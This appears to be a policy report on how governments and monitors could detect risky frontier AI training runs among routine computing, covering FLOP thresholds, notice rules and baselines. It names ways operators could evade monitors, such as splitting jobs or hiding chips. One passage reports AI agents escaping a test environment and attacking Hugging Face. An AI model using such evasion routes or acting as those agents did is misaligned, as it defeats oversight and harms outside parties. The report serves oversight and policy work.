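# Telling routine large-scale AI computing from preparation for a risky training run

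## What happens before and during a large training run

Companies train artificial intelligence models by running enormous amounts of calculation over text, images and other data until the models perform well. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. New abilities, including dangerous ones, will probably appear first in the models that took the most computing to train, so governments and researchers have proposed rules that would ban some training runs or allow them only after notice or approval. In this report, a *risky run* is any run that such a rule would cover, whether or not it turns out to be dangerous.

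The *monitor*, the party that watches for risky runs, has to notice one early enough to stop or inspect it. This is hard mostly because a company preparing for a risky run buys chips, builds data centres and reserves computing time, which it also does to serve its customers. The monitor also has little to start from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on computing totals that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Most monitoring methods are still proposals or experiments, and only a few are law or everyday commercial practice.

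### Training, inference and the machines that do them

A modern AI model is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a *weight*, a number that sets the connection's strength. In training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Inference* is the use of a finished model to produce outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and it doesn't change the weights.

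*Pre-training* comes first and gives the model its broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Fine-tuning* then continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images, to improve the model in one domain. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. Producing those attempts is inference and takes up much of the time, so reinforcement learning is hard to recognise from outside.

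All three are training because they change the weights. Developers call the last two *post-training*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and extra computing at the time of use. A monitor who looks only for giant pre-training runs therefore misses a growing share of that progress.

A training run's size is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips achieve 34% of their top speed. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the Safety Report by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

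AI chips, or *accelerators*, do many simple calculations in parallel. A *cluster* is a group of accelerators connected by links fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A *data centre* is a building that houses one or more clusters and supplies power and cooling. The links matter because the chips in a training run must repeatedly calculate, then exchange and combine their results. Each cycle lasts about a second in the power model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator, the party that runs the chips, could divide a large job among several smaller data centres instead of running it in one.

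### From chip order to public release

Before a large training run, the developer, or a cloud company on its behalf, orders chips from a supply chain with very few firms. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Someone must then find a site, secure electricity, and put up a building with heavy cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal such sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 60,000 would need about 60 megawatts.

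Once the chips are in place, engineers run heavy workloads on the cluster to find faulty parts and slow links. Meanwhile, researchers train small models to compare designs, algorithms and datasets, because finding a mistake there costs much less than finding it two months into the main run. Then the main run starts. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run to show up as tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant load, with little traffic to or from the internet. Afterwards, developers usually alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specification, then release it or use it inside the company without announcing it.

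The table measures time back from the end of the main run. If a regime treats post-training as part of the same run, the end point is later.

| Stage | Trace it leaves | Who can see it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered | Orders, invoices, shipments | Chip makers, sellers, customs and export officials | Before the end of the run by its whole length plus delivery and installation time |
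| Site powered and built | Permits, grid connections, cooling equipment, new buildings | Local officials, grid companies, anyone with satellite images | Often a year or more before the end; less if the operator converts an existing building |
| Cluster tested | Short periods of heavy load, fault logs | Operator, cloud provider, perhaps the electricity supplier | Shortly before the run starts |
| Small trial runs | Many short jobs on a fraction of the chips | Operator, cloud provider | Before the run and often throughout it |
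| Main run | One long job on much of the cluster, steady load, regular exchanges between chips | Operator, cloud provider, anyone with a suitable power meter on the site | From the first day of the run, so at most its own length before the end |
| Post-training | Smaller training jobs mixed with inference | Operator, cloud provider | Mostly after the main run |
| Evaluation | Inference on test questions, access for testers | Operator, cloud provider, outside testers if invited | During the run and after it |
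| Deployment | User traffic, announcements | The public, or only staff if use is internal | Often weeks or months after training ends |

The monitor cares about *lead time*, the interval between a signal and the moment the run could be finished. A signal from the run itself can give no more lead time than the length of the run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, found from 38 leading language models that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that the practical limit is around nine months, with a 90% interval from about six to fourteen months. Beyond that limit, the developer would do better to wait, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would catch up.

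More chips would shorten the nine months. The 90-day run on 60,000 H100s would take 45 days on 120,000 if the larger cluster worked as efficiently. A monitor who needed two weeks of readings to be sure would then have a month left to act. The product launch comes too late to serve as a warning, because Epoch AI notes that developers often announce a model weeks or months after they finish training it.

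Chip orders and construction give more warning of a training run, but they are less specific. A cluster lasts for years and serves many jobs, so a purchase in one year may precede dozens of training runs, none of which the buyer had planned at the time. A company that already owns a big enough cluster can also begin its next run without buying chips or building anything, and the first trace of that run may be a change in what the chips are doing. A developer that rents its chips leaves a different early trace, the reservation in the cloud provider's records.

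### Why ordinary business leaves the same traces

Suppose a customer rents 60,000 chips for three months. Heim and colleagues point out that a given set of chips can be used for one large training run, several small ones, or running a deployed model for users. The bill, purchase order, and satellite images could be identical in all three cases. An observer can tell them apart only by seeing how the chips work together.

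Even then, a trace does not always identify the activity that produced it. Large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling, and Ansari concludes that power use alone cannot distinguish them from AI training. The once-a-second rhythm narrows the possibilities, though Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other work with a similar cycle would also trigger their detector. Small trial runs are even harder to interpret, because AI researchers routinely do them and nothing about one shows whether a forbidden run will follow.

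Counting chips does not help the monitor either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The 60,000 chips in the example above are about 0.3% of that, so even if a monitor accounted for 99% of the world's stock, the remaining 1% would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, provided that the missing chips could work together.

Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They could not resolve this and other differences, so the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Better instruments would have narrowed the gap, but someone would still have had to decide how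 much doubt to accept.

### Who might be watching

Four kinds of monitor recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in what they can get hold of.

A cloud provider has the closest technical view. It already records who rented which hardware and for how long, along with power and network use across the cluster, so that it can bill customers and maintain its machines. Some providers also collect *telemetry*, which is data from the chips themselves, such as how busy they are. Heim and colleagues explain that providers do not normally see a customer's code or data. Each provider also knows only its own customers. Some have a conflict of interest, because several leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. The firm best placed to report a risky run may therefore be the one training the model.

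A regulator has legal powers but lacks technical access. It can demand records, require notice before training and punish false notices, but only where the law allows it and only within its jurisdiction. According to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a proposal to combine a regulator's authority with a provider's access. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would check the notice before handing over the chips.

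A treaty body's access would depend on what its members signed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, six satellite surveillance, and only four verification features on the chips themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a technical body to monitor chip use, and suggests that power draw, heat and network traffic at a data centre's perimeter could give some clues about the work inside. It cites as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspections.

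A rival state may have no right of entry, but it can still use satellites, informants and intercepted communications. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts such intelligence work among six possible layers of verification and notes that a state may be able to do it alone, though outsiders would struggle to check its findings. An agreement could give rivals more information, starting with *declarations*, the operators' own statements of what their chips are doing or will do. The US and China are some way from such an agreement. In September 2026, their officials discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even a working version would not give notice of training.

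### Three questions to keep apart

Whatever its access, a monitor examining a suspicious cluster needs to find out whether the cluster is being used for training, whether the training is large enough to matter, and whether it is risky. It is easy to mistake a yes to one of these questions for a yes to all three.

Heim and colleagues distinguish *workload classification*, which identifies the kind of job, from *compute accounting*, which estimates how much computing it used. Running a popular chatbot may keep 60,000 chips busy for months without any training. A university group that fine-tunes a small model is training, but it uses too little computing to be covered by any proposal aimed at frontier models.

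The second question is often easier to answer, so a monitor can take it first. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time gives an upper limit on the compute any single job on that hardware could have used. If that limit is below the *compute threshold*, the number of FLOP above which a rule applies, the monitor can set the case aside without learning what the job was. This doesn't work if the job continues elsewhere, because a customer with accounts at several providers can stay below the threshold at each.

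A run's size and type still do not settle whether it is risky. Two runs may produce the same readings on every meter even though only one has approval. Some rules also depend on facts that no meter records. US Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but a cloud provider could not ordinarily have known which customers were training such models. Breaking a rule is also different from causing harm. Baker and colleagues point out that even solid proof that a developer stayed under a FLOP limit, or that its model scored below a set threshold on a danger test, does not show whether the limit or threshold was the right one. Answering that requires a separate analysis of the rule, which closer monitoring of the cluster does not provide.

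## Deciding which runs count as risky and when notice is due

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists. A rule meant to stop or inspect a training run in time therefore needs a stand-in for danger that the developer knows in advance and an outsider can check. The rule must also say whether planning, starting or completing the run triggers the duty to give notice. The main laws and proposals all use the run's total compute as the stand-in, but they differ over the trigger, which determines how much warning a monitor gets.

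### The case for counting FLOP

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, base their argument on *scaling laws*, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its *loss*, the size of its prediction errors. More compute tends to lower loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model could do more damage if misused. More people would also rely on it, so its failures would affect more people.

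Compute has practical advantages too. Developers can easily estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so training a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 FLOP. A cloud provider can check the amount without learning the developer's secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, so avoiding the rule this way still partly serves its purpose. Since compute costs money, a threshold mostly doesn't affect small companies and universities.

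Heim and Koessler accept that some other measures track risk better, including risk estimates, tests of a model's capabilities, and *effective compute*, which adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in algorithms. All are harder to measure, and capability tests can only be run once there is a model to test.

OpenAI has since run into the same difficulty. In November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds based on *perplexity* (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other evaluations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify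 OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code, whereas more people can check a FLOP total, though it is a cruder measure.

### What the count leaves out

Two training runs of equal size can produce models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are, because danger also depends on algorithms, data and safeguards. A model trained on virus genomes may be more worrying than a far larger one that writes advertisements. US Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Algorithms also improve, so the compute needed for a given ability falls over time. Techniques applied after pre-training can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Hooker, a critic to whom Heim and Koessler respond, warned in 2024 that compute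 thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler accept most of this but reply that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the safeguards required would depend on the test results. If the filter catches a harmless model, the company has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is worse, and they leave part of that problem to other laws.

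That is a good answer for a rule that only requires notice. It is weaker where officials want to stop a run before it finishes, because they cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. Developers can test partly trained versions. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI preparedness framework*. But the last doubling uses half of the total compute, so in a steady 90-day run the final test before completion could come as early as day 45. Before the run starts, officials have only the planned FLOP total, the developer's account of its data and safeguards, and tests of earlier models.

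Researchers and lawmakers also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning adds little, and developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep re-measuring it. The EU AI Act's Recital 111 also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

The narrower count would be much easier for a monitor to apply, because it covers one long job on a large cluster. Under the broader count, a developer could cross the threshold by fine-tuning a model that was already just below it, and nobody watching the cluster would see anything unusual. The EU total also includes synthetic data generation, which is inference and changes no weights.

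Even so, counting only pre-training is less adequate than it used to be, because it misses large reinforcement-learning runs. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Reinforcement learning has become more important since then, and by August 2026 OpenAI was treating a single large reinforcement-learning run as a safety decision in its own right.

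### Where governments and treaty drafters put the line

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose *systemic risk*, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify, starting when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies plan large runs around a fixed budget of chips and time, so they should normally know before a run starts that it will cross the threshold.

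Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The order was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Companies had to tell the government about planned and ongoing work on models above that threshold. They also had to report computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever they used them for. The order ended at about the time the largest runs were reaching its general threshold.

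In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the order's reporting duty quarterly. Companies would have reported any run above 10^26 FLOP that they planned for the next six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

State laws use the same number for a different purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, and to report serious incidents, but not to announce a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the California law, accordingly covers models the company has deployed to outside users and, in some cases, models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes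 effect in January 2027, also applies above 10^26 FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025, sets by far the strictest threshold. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, with lower limits for post-training. Inference would remain legal. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including this one, would require an authority's approval before training. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP based on compute alone, which goes well beyond Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute as a first filter.

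A lower threshold also means that monitors have to find smaller sites. If 60,000 H100 chips can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, then in the same time 6,000 could reach the EU's threshold, 600 could reach the treaty's ban, and six could complete a run large enough to require approval. A site with 600 H100s would need about 0.6 megawatts, too little to spot reliably in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as a threshold falls. Inspectors could still supervise known sites and track new chips, but more actors could break the agreement and enforcement would cost more. The draft treaty therefore depends on gathering chips into monitored facilities first.

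Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a fixed threshold that once covered only exceptional runs soon covers ordinary commercial ones. They see reasons to lower thresholds as algorithms improve, and to raise them if models above the threshold turn out to pose little risk or if the rules start to burden many smaller companies.

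### Plan, start or completion

In the 90-day run described earlier, compute accumulates steadily to just over 10^26 FLOP. If the developer must give notice when the run starts, the monitor has 90 days to act. Requiring notice of the plan adds the time between the decision to train and the start of the run. If notice is due only after the run crosses a compute threshold, the time left depends on the threshold. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 9, so even if the provider takes the full two weeks that the EU allows, 67 days remain. It passes 10^26 FLOP on the last day, too late for the monitor to interrupt it.

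| Rule | Line | What triggers notice or approval | Warning before this run ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Knowing that the model will meet the line, or meeting it | More than 90 days if the provider notifies before the start; 67 if it waits until the last permitted day after crossing | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Planned or ongoing work | More than 90 days if the company reports the plan | Revoked January 2025 |
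| Commerce Department proposal | 10^26 FLOP | Quarterly report on plans for the next six months | About six to nine months, if the company plans that far ahead | Not final when the order ended |
| California's Act | 10^26 FLOP | Release of the model | None | In force |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for a ban | Plan | The run could not lawfully start | Proposal |

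A planning trigger gives the most warning but is the hardest to enforce. A plan exists in budgets and meetings before it shows up on any cluster, and a developer can say that it hasn't decided yet. Chip purchases and small trial runs don't prove that it has. The Commerce Department's fixed six-month horizon would have helped, because a company that left a large run out of a quarterly report and started it soon afterward would have had to explain the omission.

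Notice duties are useful even against developers who ignore them. Once the law requires notice, failing to give it is a breach, so the monitor only has to show that an unreported run exceeded the threshold, not that the model is dangerous.

Recent American proposals would, to varying degrees, move government oversight closer to the start of training. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's blueprint of the same month would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models but not approve or block them. OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks.

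By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive had gone further, outlining five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that authorities could block training if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Because that power would depend on capability, a monitor would still need a measure available before or during the run.

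The same problem is worse for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. A monitor could not apply that term to a training run until someone defined it by a number or a test.

### The developers' own gates

Leading developers have written policies on when they will hold back a model, and most of the checks come at release. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment. Only "Critical" capability, which could open entirely new routes to severe harm, also requires safeguards during development.

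In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the higher level, Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. In the meantime, OpenAI would run smaller training jobs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

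Outside observers would have had trouble detecting this hold because the smaller jobs continued, so OpenAI's clusters may have stayed busy. Press accounts were also imprecise. The AFP report *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, published in The Straits Times, called the postponed job the biggest training run the company had ever planned, but OpenAI's own sentence was only about reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave no timetable for resuming, so outsiders did not know when to look for the run.

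In September OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then proposed a more formal requirement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, which calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal draws on the *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to development, including training. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

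This proposal is narrower than a rule that no frontier run may start without a safety case. Read literally, "continuing" a run allows the developer to begin first and document later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the proposal excludes pre-training and deployment. The guidelines' recommendations include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do during training and alerts that can pause a run automatically. Those measures could limit the damage from a run that goes wrong, but they would not give anyone outside the company notice that a run was about to begin.

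OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Training is part of the research stage, so the first review comes when a model is about to move to internal deployment.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that let four independent assessors examine partly trained models and monitoring systems where their work requires it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

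On 30 November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve its weight security and alignment work. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after a model finishes training before using it in research on future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

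Anthropic's announcement gives a monitor rough advance notice that a large run is due at a named company in January at the earliest. California's law would have required nothing until the model's release. But the announcement included no FLOP total or site, and the company can change its plans. Developers face the same uncertainty about one another. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

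## Establishing what normal activity looks like

To call a cluster suspicious, a monitor has to know how large an ordinary cluster is, how much power it draws, and how its operator divides the chips between training and serving customers. This description of permitted activity is called a *baseline*. Baselines for AI go out of date quickly because leading developers have been tripling or quadrupling their computing capacity every year and keep changing what they use it for.

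### How fast ordinary clusters are growing

OpenAI has the clearest record because it is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same top speed. By that measure, OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 to about 1.74 million. The same source puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million at the end of 2025, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs at about 1 million and SpaceXAI at about 0.6 million. These are loose estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

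Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at that date, and that the global stock tripled during 2025. The five developers above probably used less than half of it. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller language-model companies, openly available models, recommendation systems, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. A baseline drawn only from those five developers would therefore leave out most of the world's AI chips.

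The growth seems to have continued in 2026. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

It is harder to say how many models have passed the legal thresholds. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, so a count from public information will probably be too low. Its estimates for OpenAI alone suggest that models above the thresholds were already routine by then. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, released in 2024, between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is probably above the EU's threshold. It estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the efficiency assumed for the 60,000-chip run described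 earlier, that comes to between 0.7 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 may or may not have passed the American threshold.

A monitor can also estimate how many such runs existing hardware could support at once. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had enough chips for 29 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, if it had used every chip for them.

### Most research computing is not the final run

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on training and research, according to Epoch AI's reading of investor documents that journalists had seen. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The totals are approximate because the documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter.

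Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their computing costs when they went public. Final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if one family of models, whose training cost is very uncertain, is excluded. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

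Signs of training on a large developer's chips are weak evidence that a major run is under way, because most of the research budget goes to other work. The budget is also a poor guide to the size of the next run. OpenAI's research and development spending on computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

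There is also no standard split between research and serving customers. Research and development took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 but only about half of its computing in 2025. Anthropic moved the other way: according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, training, research and internal use took at least half of its computing bill in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% a year later, when serving customers took at most 27%. Anthropic also describes its computing as a single resource shared across all workloads, so a monitor can't assume that a building that served customers last month still does.

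### What happens to a fixed alarm

Suppose that at the end of 2023 a monitor had set an alarm for any cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI could barely have built one such cluster from all the chips it used then. The table shows how many it could have built since, and what share of its chips it would have needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 60,000 H100s.

| End of year | OpenAI's fleet, in H100-equivalents | Clusters of 100,000 it could fill | Share of the fleet needed for the run |
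|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 3 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 17 | 3% |

The number of clusters is an upper limit, because OpenAI spreads its chips over many sites. But if the fleet grows fourfold again in 2026, the limit will be 69. Investigators would have to spend time on each of those alarms, even if none of them came from a forbidden run.

Some individual sites also exceed the alarm threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 at the end of 2025, and xAI was aiming for 1.4 million at Colossus 2.

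The last column of the table shows that a run of a given size also becomes harder to detect as the fleet grows. In 2023 a run of 10^26 FLOP would have used most of OpenAI's computing fleet, and anyone who could see the company's total use would have noticed. Two years later the same run would have used 3% of the fleet, less than the ordinary variation a monitor should expect in a fleet that quadruples in a year.

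An alarm set at a fixed number of megawatts also allows larger clusters to pass as the power needed per unit of computing falls. OpenAI's fleet needed roughly 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025. (The 2023 power figure is heavily rounded, so the 1.9 could be off by a quarter.) At those rates, a 100-megawatt alarm would have allowed a cluster of about 50,000 H100-equivalents to pass in 2023 and one of about 90,000 in 2025.

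### Three ways to keep the comparison current

One remedy is a *moving baseline*, which raises the alarm level as the industry grows. The monitor might flag only the largest 5% of clusters each year, or those several times the average size. This keeps the number of alarms manageable but ignores more and more capacity. An alarm level that started at 100,000 H100-equivalents and grew in step with OpenAI's fleet would have reached 1.7 million by the end of 2025. A cluster just below that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days, if the job used all the chips efficiently. A moving baseline would also miss a build-up by every developer, since no company would stand out.

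The monitor could instead compare each operator with its own history. That would catch a university or small cloud customer that suddenly took 60,000 chips. It would work less well on the companies most able to carry out a risky run, because they have done large runs before and their next one might look like the last. It would also set off false alarms. Anthropic's computing bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI. A monitor with years of readings from that building would then have compared Anthropic's work with xAI's. New operators have no history, and an operator that grows steadily may never depart far enough from its recent past to trigger an alarm.

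A monitor that compares its readings with the operator's declared schedule doesn't have to guess what is normal. If an operator has declared that a cluster will serve customers until March, and the readings look like training in January, the monitor can ask why. This method would miss a risky run that the operator had declared as permitted work with similar readings, unless the monitor could check the declaration, for instance by re-running samples of the declared jobs. It would also miss anything on chips that the operator had left out of the declaration. Honest developers change their plans too. When Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November to January, any schedule it had filed in October would have been wrong by two months.

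A monitor could reasonably combine these remedies. A ban on runs above a certain FLOP total still applies when dozens of companies can afford such runs, so the monitor has to keep the fixed threshold. It also needs a way to decide which of the many cases above the threshold to examine first, and histories and declared schedules can both help. The moving baseline is the weakest of the three remedies because it becomes more lenient just as the capacity for risky runs spreads.

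All of these comparisons track computing, so they can miss a change in what the computing achieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and thought the most likely cause was Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It also cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks. If METR is right, even a perfect record of cluster sizes would not have shown the change.

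### Verified compute allocation disclosure

Histories and schedules both depend on information that companies mostly keep private. To obtain it, the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed in November 2026 that each company regularly report how much of its computing goes to each kind of work, and that an outside auditor check the figures (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). No such system is operating yet.

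Lifland's aim is *pacing*, or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. He argues that almost every plan for pacing, short of switching off the chips, needs these disclosures. If a rule required approval before training, for example, a company could follow it on the chips that auditors can see and break it on others. He also thinks delaying large runs is not enough, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and capabilities could jump when the runs went ahead. He therefore wants auditors to track experiments too.

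Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure, which with Lifland's account of the audit runs as follows.

1. **Log each job.** The company keeps a database of all the computing it uses, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the entry gives the owner, type of chip, time, code and datasets, with links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it gives the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output feeds into training.
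2. **Label it.** AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal inference that supports them.
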